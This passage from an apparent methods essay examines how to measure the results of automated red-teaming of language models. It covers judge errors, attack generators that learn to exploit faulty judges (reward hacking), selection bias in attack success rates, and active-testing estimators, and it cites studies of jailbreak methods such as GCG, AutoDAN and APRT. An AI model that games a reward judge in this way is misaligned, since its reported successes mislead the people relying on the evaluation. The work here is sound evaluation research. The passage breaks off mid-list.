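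The evidence for simply picking the most uncertain attacks is therefore weak. Even for text classifiers, where uncertainty ought to help most, Hassan and colleagues found only a small and inconsistent gain over random choice. Choosing uncertain candidates from different clusters has somewhat better support, and it deals directly with near-duplicates. The shop could also try it easily, since its surrogate already uses embeddings. But clustering only spreads queries over the messages that the generator writes. If 85% of those begin the same way, clustering can't restore the attacks that the generator has stopped producing. Restoring them requires a change to the training, such as a coverage reward or a reset.

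A proper comparison would be expensive because runs vary so much. Across Tava's four runs with a retrained target at the full learning rate, diversity retention after 12 updates had a standard deviation of 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two selection rules at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.09^2}{0.1^2} \approx 13$$

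runs for each rule. After 24 updates, the standard deviation across the three earlier runs was only about 0.03, so a few runs of that length might be enough.

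## Can the judge be trusted on the selected cases?

Suppose the shop's judge is a language model that sometimes mistakes an expired discount code for the real one. This hardly matters in a random sample of replies, because the bot seldom mentions expired codes. But if a generator gets the same reward for an expired code as for a real leak, and expired codes are easier to elicit, it will learn to elicit them.

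Selection increases judge error in two ways. A loop that trains on judged successes learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly counts as a success. A loop that selects uncertain cases collects replies that are hard to label, so more of its labels are wrong.

### Training on the judge's mistakes

Suppose 99% of the generator's messages ask for the real code and get it 5% of the time. The other 1% draw out expired codes, and the judge counts those replies as leaks 40% of the time. If the generator trains on every judged success and reproduces their mix exactly, each round multiplies the ratio of expired-code messages to the rest by 40/5 = 8.

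| Rounds of training | Expired-code messages | Success rate according to the judge | Real leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 39% | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 34.3% | 0.8% |

The reported success rate rises more than sixfold while the real rate falls by five-sixths. If the shop had checked the judge before training, it would have found that 93% of the judged successes were real, but after three rounds only 2% are.

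Repeated attempts inflate the measured failure rate even without any training. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, and its mistakes are independent, then a target that never fails has an 18% chance of appearing to fail at least once in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred attempts.

The problem is hard to see when the same judge supplies both the reward and the final score. In one baseline in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier, both rewards the generator and decides which attacks succeeded. That baseline could score high because its attacks are better or because the classifier wrongly counts them as successful.

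### Borderline cases and a missing "unsure" option

The best-documented example of borderline labelling comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations that introduce an injury to a character. Contractors then rewrote stories until the classifier accepted them even though someone still got hurt. The classifier was the target of these attacks, and people judged whether the stories contained an injury.

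Two people labelled each test example. They disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Some of that gap arises because only 2.4% of the ordinary examples contained an injury, and most of the rest were probably easy to label. But the contractors also tended to submit ambiguous cases, particularly against the more robust classifiers. An implied injury is easier to get past a classifier than an explicit one.

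When labelling the training data, labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the team treated "Unsure" as an injury to make the classifier cautious. A miscommunication with the labelling company removed the "Unsure" option for the ordinary test set, and the team then removed it for the adversarial test set too, for consistency. As a result, many borderline adversarial examples were labelled "Yes" and counted as successful attacks.

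This probably made the final classifier look less robust than it was. Contractors with an editing tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. If a tenth of the original classifier's failures were borderline, compared with half of the final one's, finding a clear failure would have taken about 14 minutes in the original and 52 minutes in the final one, a 3.6-fold improvement instead of a twofold one. Those shares are invented, but a researcher who rated ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier they came from, found the attacks on the later classifiers less severe. After about an hour of trying, another member of the team still found a clear failure, an unambiguous death that the classifier accepted.

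Ambiguity also matters when failures are very rare, because the measured failure rate may then depend mostly on how people label a few doubtful sentences. On about 100,000 ordinary examples, the final classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries. In one, a character "didn't look so good" when last seen, which might mean he was drunk. In the other, the text only hints that somebody died in the past.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried something close to uncertainty selection. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing stories on which the two gave very different answers, since one of them had to be wrong. They wanted stories with injuries that a classifier had missed, but they often got harmless stories that one had wrongly flagged, and the stories also became repetitive. They collected no rigorous data on this, but the result makes sense because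 disagreement doesn't show which classifier is wrong.

### How far apart were the success rates in 2024?

When Jiang and colleagues tested APRT in 2024, they graded the same attacks by the ordinary attack success rate, their own measure (the attack effectiveness rate), and human evaluation. Human evaluators counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful and did what the request asked. If the request was for malicious code, for example, general remarks without code counted as a failed attack.

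Each cell gives the ordinary success rate, the attack effectiveness rate and the human figure, all in percent. GCG is a gradient-based search, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, and ReNeLLM uses language models to rewrite requests.

| Target | GCG | AutoDAN | ReNeLLM | APRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 46.9 / 58.8 / 57 | 97.5 / 74.8 / 67 | not tested | 37.5 / 74.6 / 70 |
| Llama-2 | 32.1 / 21.5 / 27 | 65.8 / 42.5 / 29 | 47.9 / 12.8 / 16 | 47.5 / 49.2 / 51 |
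| Llama-3 | 0.4 / 0 / 1 | 18.3 / 7.7 / 8 | not tested | 57.5 / 56.3 / 54 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 / 0.6 / 1 | 28.8 / 22.9 / 18 | 82.1 / 39 / 35 | 59.4 / 46 / 50 |
| Claude-3.5 | 11.5 / 0 / 0 | 23.1 / 1.5 / 2 | 19.2 / 1 / 4 | 47.3 / 25 / 39 |

On GPT-4o, the ordinary rate for GCG was 38.8%, but people counted only 1% of its attacks as successes. For ReNeLLM, the figures were 82.1% and 35%. The leading method on GPT-4o also changes with the measure, from ReNeLLM by the ordinary rate to APRT by human judgment.

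The ordinary rate can also be too low. APRT's rate on Vicuna was 37.5%, while people put it at 70%. A measure that looks for refusal phrases would undercount successful attacks if replies contained both a warning and the harmful content.

The attack effectiveness rate uses the same test as APRT's selection rule, in which two reward models must score a reply as both unsafe and helpful. Across the 18 combinations in the table, this rate differs from the human figure by an average of 4 points, while the ordinary rate differs by an average of 18.

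The two large exceptions are AutoDAN on Llama-2, which the measure scored at 42.5% and people scored at 29%, and APRT on Claude-3.5, which the measure scored at 25% and people scored at 39%. The human figures are whole percentages, which would fit samples of 100 replies. If so, each has a standard error of up to five points, so most of the smaller gaps could be chance, but these two probably aren't.

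APRT's own column is a useful test for exploitation, because its generator trained on examples selected by the same reward models. If the generator had learned to exploit them, the measure should be well above the human figure. It is 4.6 points above on Vicuna and 2.3 on Llama-3, and below on the other three targets. So there is little sign of exploitation, perhaps because exploiting both reward models at once is harder than exploiting one. However, Jiang and colleagues warn that the reward models become less accurate as attacks become more sophisticated, and the loop is meant to produce more sophisticated attacks.

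These are results for models from 2024 or earlier, and a language model that reads the whole reply has since become a common judge.

### Language-model judges under attack

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares two kinds of judge with human majority votes on 596 replies: a classifier trained for the task and general chat models given grading instructions. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

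The reported rate of harmful replies is the true rate times the judge's recall divided by its precision. If the true rate were 40%, then for the same target and attacks, the reported rate would be $40\% \times 0.974/0.835 \approx 47\%$ with the classifier as judge. With a chat model whose precision was 0.9, it would be 29% if the model's recall were 0.65, and 3% if its recall were 0.06.

The paper recommends measuring the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample and correcting the success rate for precision. That is a good start, but the correction has to include recall too, because correcting for precision alone would lower the 3% further, to 2.4%.

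Precision also depends on how often the target really fails. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, its precision is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If the target fails on 50% of prompts, 98% of the responses the judge flags are real failures. If it fails on 1%, only 31% are. So a judge that performs well on a balanced test set can be wrong about most of the responses it flags from a well-defended target.

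Usually the judge's error rates change as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges after changes in the attack, the target model or the category of harm. To remove the effect of the failure rate, its first experiment used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pair of model and attack. Judges were still poor at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones across different attacks. An attack that confused a judge on one model's replies didn't necessarily do so on another's. In an attack loop, an earlier check of the judge may therefore no longer hold once the target or generator has changed.

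Testers can also attack the judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) attacked four open safety judges by changing the style of replies and by editing replies to mislead the judge, and counted both missed failures and false alarms. One of the four, Llama Guard 3, is also APRT's safety reward model. Counting the two errors separately is useful because false alarms train the generator to produce useless attacks, whereas missed failures make the loop discard attacks that worked.

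### Training the judge on the target's own replies

One remedy is to build a judge for the particular target. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, did this to find prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. Their method has three steps:

1. Explore. Sample many of the target's outputs, group them by similarity and draw evenly from the groups.
2. Establish. Have people label the sample, and train five classifiers on the labels.
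3. Exploit. Train a generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward for outputs that the classifiers consider false and a bonus for varied prompts.

People labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team added "neither" after seeing that many statements were opinions or were too vague or obscure. For comparison, the team also trained classifiers on ChatGPT's labels for the same statements and on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims.

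| Source of labels | Classifier accuracy on true / false / neither | Outputs classified as false before the attack | After the attack | What the attacks produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 78% / 75% / no such label | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text that made no true or false claim |
| ChatGPT | 87% / 63% / 58% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and nonsense resembling code |
| People | 90% / 44% / 19% | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics that resembled misinformation |

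Each of the three attacks succeeded according to the classifier used to reward it, and the attack using the CREAK classifier had the highest success rate. But with the CREAK and ChatGPT classifiers, the outputs had no apparent tendency to be false, so the generators had found text that the classifiers misclassified.

Accuracy didn't predict which classifier the generator would exploit. The classifier trained on people's labels was the least accurate on false statements and on "neither", though each classifier was tested against its own kind of label. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on outputs that a generator has searched for.

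The comparison also shows that using the target's own outputs and including a "neither" option aren't enough, because the ChatGPT classifier had both. Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels were key. ChatGPT agreed with people on only 54% of the statements.

It is less clear whether the classifier trained on human labels found real falsehoods. Casper and colleagues report no human check of the final outputs, and many of the printed examples are fragments that are hard to call true or false. The classifier had also seen very little about politics. Among the statements that people had labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues take the generator's move to politics despite this as a sign that the classifier had generalised, but the generator could also have moved there because the classifier was unreliable on that topic.

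A smaller experiment in the same paper has a better check. The team tried to make GPT-2 write toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of the human labeller. They trained new classifiers on the original classifier's labels, attacked the new ones, and then scored the results with the original. The original flagged under 1% of outputs before the attack and 31% after, so much of what the generator learned did elicit toxic text by the original classifier's standard. The shop could run a similar check by having people label a sample of attacks after training as well as before.

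### Repairing the reward model along with the target

A target that trains on a faulty reward model can also inherit its faults. Liang, Ma and colleagues, in *ARES*, look for cases where the target and its reward model fail together. For each adversarial prompt, a language model also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. A separate language-model judge grades the target's reply from 0 (safe) to 5. The results fall into three types:

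- The reward model scores the prepared harmful reply highly, though the target doesn't give a harmful reply itself.
- The target gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it low.
- The target gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, so further training would encourage it.

The program first repairs the reward model, using the cases it got wrong, and then retrains the target with the repaired reward model. Training the target first would reinforce the harmful replies that the unrepaired reward model scores highly.

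On DoNotAnswer, a set of adversarial instructions, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, but it became slightly worse at recognising harmless requests that deserve an answer (95.2% to 93.4%). The full repair retrained both the reward model and the target, Qwen3-1.7B. The target then gave safe replies to 95% of HarmBench requests when the repair used 4,000 examples, and 91% when it used 2,000. When the team retrained only the target, on 3,000 prompts, it gave safe replies to 86%. The full repair did better than this even with 2,000 examples, which suggests that fixing the reward model helped.

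After each success, the loop also multiplies the chance of reusing the same topic, persona, goal or tactic by up to 1.4, depending on the scores from the judge and the reward model. This selection is adaptive but doesn't use a measure of uncertainty, and it can amplify the judge's false alarms in the same way as training on successes.

Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 replies from the search, and three people agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" labels. But this check took place when failures were common, with the search finding them on 63.5% of attempts. In a second round against the repaired target, the discovery rate fell to 4.3%, and the remaining cases were often ambiguous. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of safe replies, the measured discovery rate would be 4% even for a target that never failed. People would need to label the second-round cases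 to know how many were real failures.

The team is only partly right to argue that training the target on the repaired reward model's scores, instead of the judge's, avoids circularity. The judge helped choose the examples for both repairs, and a language-model judge also produced the final safety rates. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the loop won't look for that harm, the repair won't fix it and the final score won't include it.

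### A second judge that the generator has never trained on

If the shop had also scored its attacks with a second judge that recognises expired codes, the success rate under that judge would have fallen from 5% to 1% while the rate under the first judge rose to 34%. A gap like this is a warning sign that the generator is exploiting the first judge.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a generator, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on rewards from a language-model judge that followed a written rubric for each goal. The team then scored attacks on unfamiliar goals with detectors from garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The trained generator still did better than the untrained one, so at least part of its improvement didn't depend on the judge that rewarded it.

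The team saw more reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and simpler attacks when it trained a generator on one goal with one garak detector as the reward. This experiment changed both the judge and the number of goals, so it doesn't show that language-model judges are harder to exploit than detectors. The difference may come from using many different rubrics, since a trick that fools one may fail on the next.

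*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains a generator for longer conversations, also used a separate judge, GPT-4o, for the final test. Human labels agreed substantially with the automated scores. The paper still lists reward hacking as a basic problem and suggests combining several reward models or adding human checks.

A second judge can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the first. Many judges are language models trained on similar text, so shared mistakes are likely. In ARES, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the judge on 97% to 98% of labels, but that agreement wouldn't reveal whether both wrongly accept an expired code as a leak. A second judge also stops being a useful check once it helps choose training examples, because the generator can then learn to exploit both judges.

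### Which replies should people read?

A human reader can catch shared mistakes, but the shop only has the budget for a person to read 40 replies per round. Sending that person the judge's most uncertain cases helps with borderline replies but not with exploitation, because a generator rewarded for higher scores is pushed toward replies that the judge scores wrongly with high confidence. If the judge labels expired codes as leaks with high confidence, replies containing them never reach the person.

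Reading a random sample of the judged successes would catch this quickly. After three rounds of training in the expired-code example, the judge would flag about 69 of 200 replies, and fewer than two would be real leaks, so reading ten flagged replies would be enough to reveal the problem. A lower rate of false successes takes more reading to detect. If 10% of the judged successes were false, a random sample of ten would include no false ones 35% of the time, but a sample of forty would miss them only about 1% of the time.

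The shop also needs to read some replies that the judge marked as safe, to learn which leaks the judge misses. A small sample can easily miss them too. If 2% of those replies were really leaks, ten chosen at random would include at least one only 18% of the time. A sensible split might be 20 random replies judged as successes, 10 random replies judged as safe, and the last 10 chosen for uncertainty. The shop should use only the random samples to estimate precision and recall.

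Human labels are also imperfect. In Casper and colleagues' dataset, two people gave the same label to only 60.5% of statements, though they directly contradicted each other on 11.7%. In most of the other disagreements, one person chose "neither". Forcing a choice would have hidden that uncertainty, as it did in Redwood's test set.

The shop should therefore let its staff answer "unsure" and report the success rate both with and without those cases counted as leaks. If people read all 200 replies and found 14 clear leaks and 10 unsure cases, the rate would be 12% with the unsure cases counted as leaks and 7% otherwise. A new generator that scored 10% with every unsure reply counted as a leak might be no better than the old one.

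## What can a safety evaluation infer from the attacks found?

Even if the shop's staff label every reply correctly, a leak rate of 7% describes only the 200 messages that the shop chose to send. One confirmed leak proves that the bot can leak. To estimate how often it leaks across a larger collection of messages, such as everything customers write in a month, the shop needs to know how its 200 messages relate to that collection. A good selection rule picks messages that are more likely than most to cause a leak, so the better the rule works, the more its success rate overstates the bot's overall leak rate.

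### A pool of 10,000 prompts

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 prompts. The target fails 0.5% of the time on 9,500 ordinary ones and 30% of the time on the other 500, which touch a weak spot. Its true failure rate over the pool is

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 1.975\%.$$

A loop with a budget of 500 tests has learned where the weak spot is, so it sends 50 ordinary prompts and 450 weak-spot prompts. On average, it finds 0.25 failures with the ordinary prompts and 135 with the weak-spot prompts, for an overall attack success rate of about 27%, nearly 14 times the true rate.

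The loop can correct for this because the size of each group is known. It multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of the pool and adds the results. Averaged over many runs, this estimate equals the true rate of 1.975%, but hardly any single run comes close to it because each run tests only 50 ordinary prompts. In about 78% of runs ($0.995^{50}$), none of those prompts produces a failure, and the estimate is about 1.5%, all of it from the weak spot. In another 20% or so, exactly one does, which raises the estimate to about 3.4%.

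The usual error bar makes this worse because it is too narrow. When a run finds no failures among the ordinary prompts, the estimated variance for those prompts is zero, and the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 1.3% to 1.7%, which excludes the true rate. But zero failures in 50 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% on ordinary prompts, and so with an overall rate of up to about 7%.

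### Importance weighting and active testing

The same correction works for individual prompts. Suppose the pool has $N$ prompts, each draw picks prompt $i$ with probability $q_i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the target fails on it and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting estimates the failure rate from $M$ draws as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_{i_m}}.$$

In the loop above, a tenth of the draws fall on 9,500 ordinary prompts, so a failure on one of these gets a weight of 9.5, while a failure on a weak-spot prompt gets a weight of 1/18.

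This formula allows the same prompt to come up twice, which wastes tests. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives a version for sampling without repeats, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). Let $q_m$ be the probability that draw $m$ picks the prompt it does, out of the $N-m+1$ still untested, and let $u_m = 1/\big((N-m+1)\,q_m\big)$. This ratio is above 1 for a prompt that the rule was less likely to pick than a purely random draw would have been. LURE multiplies the result of draw $m$ by a weighted average of 1 and $u_m$:

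$$v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,u_m}{N-m}.$$

If every remaining prompt is equally likely to be picked next, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is a plain average. The same is true if the budget covers the whole pool.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, used these weights to evaluate models with fewer labels. Their method trains a surrogate to predict the model's loss on each test item, then repeatedly draws an item with probability proportional to its predicted loss and has it labelled. Every item keeps some minimum probability, because no weight can make up for items that could never be picked, as happens when a rule always takes the top-scoring item.

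On two simpler sets of images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder set about half as many. But it needed a good surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used an ordinary image classifier's own uncertainty to choose the items, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, presumably because the classifier estimated its uncertainty poorly.

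They also found that mutual information, a rule designed for learning, did worse than plain entropy for measuring the failure rate. It ignores prompts whose outcome is pure chance, but failures on those prompts still count towards that rate.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing items in proportion to the root-mean-square of their predicted loss. For a yes/no outcome, this is the square root of the failure probability, so a prompt that fails 30% of the time is drawn about 8 times as often as one that fails 0.5% of the time. Drawing in proportion to the failure probability itself would make that 60 times. The table applies several sampling rules to the pool of 10,000, assuming that each group's failure rate is already known and that the loop weights its results correctly.

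| How the loop spends 500 tests | Ordinary prompts | Weak-spot prompts | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the weak spot | 50 | 450 | 135 | 0.95 points |
| In proportion to failure rate | 120 | 380 | 115 | 0.62 points |
| At random | about 475 | about 25 | 10 | 0.62 points |
| In proportion to the square root | 355 | 145 | 45 | 0.40 points |

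The split that finds the most failures gives the least precise estimate, worse than random sampling. The square-root rule gives the most precise estimate, and random sampling would need about 1,200 tests to match it. But the rule finds only a third as many failures as the first split, so a team that wants both many failures and a precise estimate has to decide how to divide its budget between them.

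In practice, active learning loops have to guess the failure rates, and bad guesses can produce poorly calibrated weights. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that such weights from early draws stay in the estimate and can greatly increase its variance. A single failure with a weight of 100 adds 20 percentage points to an estimate from 500 tests.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied active testing to language models that classified text, for example by sentiment. It reduced the estimation error by a median of 32%, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate could choose test items for a 70-billion-parameter target. In one case it performed poorly because the dataset contained many wrong labels. The selection rule favours items the model seems likely to get wrong, so it may also pick mislabelled ones.

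Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. On the pool of 10,000, this method would do much worse if the loop tested only 50 ordinary prompts, because resampling a run that found no failures among ordinary prompts can never produce one.

### Combining a cheap judge with a few human labels

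Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method also uses cheap labels for the whole pool. Let $\tilde\ell_i$ be the cheap judge's label for item $i$ and $\tilde R$ the failure rate according to that judge. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\big(\ell_{i_m} - \lambda(\tilde\ell_{i_m} - \tilde R)\big),$$

where $\ell$ now comes from the expensive judge, usually a person, and $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the cheap one. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary LURE. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is right on average, however bad the cheap judge is, because the correction averages to zero over the pool. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. If the correction and the LURE estimate have a correlation of 0.8, the best $\lambda$ cuts the variance by 64%.

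This method would suit the shop, which has a judge's label for all 200 replies but a person's label for only 40. The shop could choose the 40 at random, giving doubtful replies a higher chance of selection. If it recorded each reply's chance, it could still estimate how many of the 200 were real leaks. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on tabular data and images, not on attacks, and it reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of queries. It also can't estimate the bot's overall leak rate from the rate for these 200 messages.

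### Why newly written prompts are hard to weight

Active testing draws from a fixed pool and records the probability $q$ of each draw. An attack generator instead writes new prompts. The same prompt could have come from several starting prompts or from an earlier version of the generator, and it then had to pass a filter and a selection rule. The true $q$ adds up the probabilities of all these routes, so the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt's text is not $q$.

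The $1/N$ part of the weight is even harder to work out. Without a pool, it has to be replaced by the probability that the message would appear in the population the shop cares about, and nobody knows how often customers write one particular sentence. If the generator has stopped writing some kind of message altogether, $q$ is zero for those messages and the estimate permanently leaves them out.

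Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of something, and that testers should say what. They define it by a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can afford. The shop could measure several such quantities:

- It could freeze the generator, have it write 1,000 new messages and send all of them. Twenty leaks would give a rate of 2%, with a 95% margin of about 0.9 points. This is the success rate of that version of the generator.
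- It could draw a random sample from its customer logs and check the bot's replies. This gives the leak rate in ordinary use.
- It could give an attacker a fixed number of tries at getting the code, and repeat this with many attackers. This gives the chance that such an attacker succeeds.

A bot might leak its code in only one in a million ordinary conversations and still leak it to most determined attackers, so a low leak rate in the logs is weak evidence of how often an attack would fail.

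### ProEval: estimating and searching with one surrogate

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to estimate a model's failure rate and to find its failures, and it chooses test questions by a different rule for each task. Before any testing, the Gaussian process learns from other models' past results which questions tend to be failed by the same models.

To estimate the failure rate, the program picks the question whose result would most reduce the uncertainty in the predicted average for the whole benchmark. It then reports that predicted average, so the estimate does not depend on the chosen questions being typical. To find failures, it picks the question with the most uncertain result from those that could plausibly cause one. It can also use a language model to write new questions modelled on these.

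The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics questions).

| | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the estimated rate, random 1% of questions | 6.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Error of the estimated rate, ProEval with 1% of questions | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Failures among random questions | 17.3% | 7.0% |
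| Failures among questions chosen to find failures | 48.0% | 30.0% |

The last two rows show selection bias in a real experiment. The same model failed on the chosen questions more often than on random ones from the same benchmark, about three times as often on StrategyQA and four times as often on GSM8K.

On four benchmarks, ProEval came within one percentage point of the true rate using 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. That precision is good for a failure rate of 17%, but it would be poor for the pool of 10,000, where the rate is 1.975%, because estimates of 1% and 2.9% would both be within a point of it.

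The method also depends on past results from similar models. When Huang and colleagues treated a benchmark as if no model had taken it, a version that relied on the questions' embeddings did worse than random sampling on three of nine datasets. Learning from the wrong models increased the error by up to 100 times, so the program gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar ones. A batch of newly generated attacks is much like a new benchmark because it has no past results to learn from. The failures in these tests were also wrong answers and disagreements with human safety ratings, and none came from someone trying to get past a defended model.

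### What CART's failure rates measure

Zhang and colleagues state that the failure rates from CART, their search over risk categories, describe what the search finds and don't estimate how often failures happen in deployment.

The CART experiments covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each run had 1,000 rounds on the two text collections and 3,200 on tasks for agents that use tools. With the same judge, CART found more failures than the stored prompts sent unchanged. The gap was largest on the agent tasks, where the stored prompts found almost none. A "failure" could belong to any of 12 risk categories, including made-up facts and needless refusals, so the totals aren't jailbreak rates.

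Another experiment shows how much these rates depend on the tester. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and used seven models in turn to write the tests and judge the replies, for a total of 49 runs. The table shows results for three of the seven test writers.

| Tests written by | Lowest failure rate with any judge | Highest | Average over seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 22.0% | 12.7% |
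| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7% | 27.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| Nobody (stored prompts, unchanged) | 0.0% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Kimi was the same in every run, so neither 8% nor 77% depends on Kimi alone. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge for 6%. The other 20% came from particular pairings of test writer and judge or from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing.

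Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the rate settles as a run gets longer. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, no judge's running average moved by more than 1.5 points between 225 and 285 tests. They take this as a sign of stability, but running averages always flatten as tests accumulate. Even if each of the last 15 tests had gone the other way, the average would have moved by about five points at most. The averages also settled at different levels depending on the judge, from 27.7% to 77.0%. A long run gives a precise result for one particular search, but it doesn't measure how often the target fails.

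### What a failed search shows

In one CART run, the first 12 rounds tested each risk category once and produced no failures. The thirteenth produced a failure, and a later one, the worst in the run, scored 4.37 out of 5 for risk. A tester who stopped after 12 rounds would have reported no failures. Even if those 12 prompts had been chosen at random, that result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence.

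When a search finds no attacks, the target may be safe or the search method may be weak. In the Kimi experiment, two of the judges recorded no failures on the stored prompts, but the same judges recorded failure rates of 74% and 68% on tests from GPT-5.5. PPO with novelty found no working attack on Gemma-2b-it, although GFlowNet training followed by imitation found many.

A tester can check the search method by planting a flaw for it to find. The shop could copy its bot, add an instruction to reveal the code to anyone who asks in French, and run the same search on the copy with the same budget. If the search misses the planted flaw, its failure to find leaks in the real bot is very weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the planted flaw, the real bot probably has no flaw that is as easy for this search to find, though it may have others.

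The rule for ending a search also affects the reported leak rate. Suppose a bot leaks on 2% of messages, and the shop sends messages until the first leak, then reports one leak divided by the number sent. The reported rate would average about 8%, because early leaks give very high rates. Fixing the number of messages in advance avoids this bias. The shop can still stop early if it only wants an example and doesn't present the result as a rate.

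### Comparing two targets with one set of attacks

Suppose two bots each leak on 500 of the same 10,000 messages, and 100 of those messages make both leak. On a test set made from the first bot's leaks, the first bot fails 100% of the time and the second fails 20%. A test set made from the second bot's leaks reverses these rates. The bots leak equally often on the full set of messages, so their ranking depends only on which bot's leaks were used to make the test set.

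Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect in tests of language understanding. For each of 18 models, they filtered four datasets by removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations, which left the questions that were hard for that model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

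The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. Models did especially badly if they shared a pretrained base with the filtering model. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, since the scores on two of the datasets ended up so close that a few questions could change the order. Filtering also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison relied partly on doubtful labels.

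Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. Comparing one model's failure rate under direct attacks with another's under transfer attacks is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. The difference between the failure rates may be statistically significant without showing which model is safer.

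The shop has two fairer options. It can run a separate search against each bot, starting from the same generator and using the same judge and budget, which tests how well each bot resists an attacker who studies it. Or it can develop attacks on a third model and send them to both bots, which tests resistance to attacks already in circulation. The bots may rank differently in the two tests. The second option is also unfair if one bot is closely related to the third model.

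### How attack sets go stale

A published set of attacks becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it. Berrada and colleagues give this leakage from tests into training data as a reason evaluators need to keep collecting new test data. Developers may train on the set deliberately, as in co-training, or accidentally, because it is on the web and ends up in the training data.

Suppose a target model fails on 20% of a published set of prompts, and its successor fails on 1%. The successor may have learned to resist these kinds of attack, or only these particular prompts. If the old model fails on 20% of new attacks of the same kinds and the successor fails on 15%, most of the apparent gain was specific to the published prompts. GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap, failing on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on 11% to nearly 50% of attacks in the held-out tests.

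Old sets of attacks are still good for catching relapses. If a new version of the bot leaks its code in response to a message that has been public for two years, something has gone wrong, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that the bot is safe.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers who train on CART's findings should keep training and test cases separate, then test the new model with unused starting cases and a new adaptive search. CART records whether each test replays a stored case, adapts one or starts from nothing. In one run of 41 tests, four came from a public benchmark case and 37 had no such source. With these records, a reader can report the failure rate for new tests separately, though a test with no recorded source may still resemble something the target has seen.

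### What a report should disclose

A reader who sees only "the attack succeeded 27% of the time" can't tell whether the target is dangerous or the search was good. The shop could prevent this by stating five things in its report:

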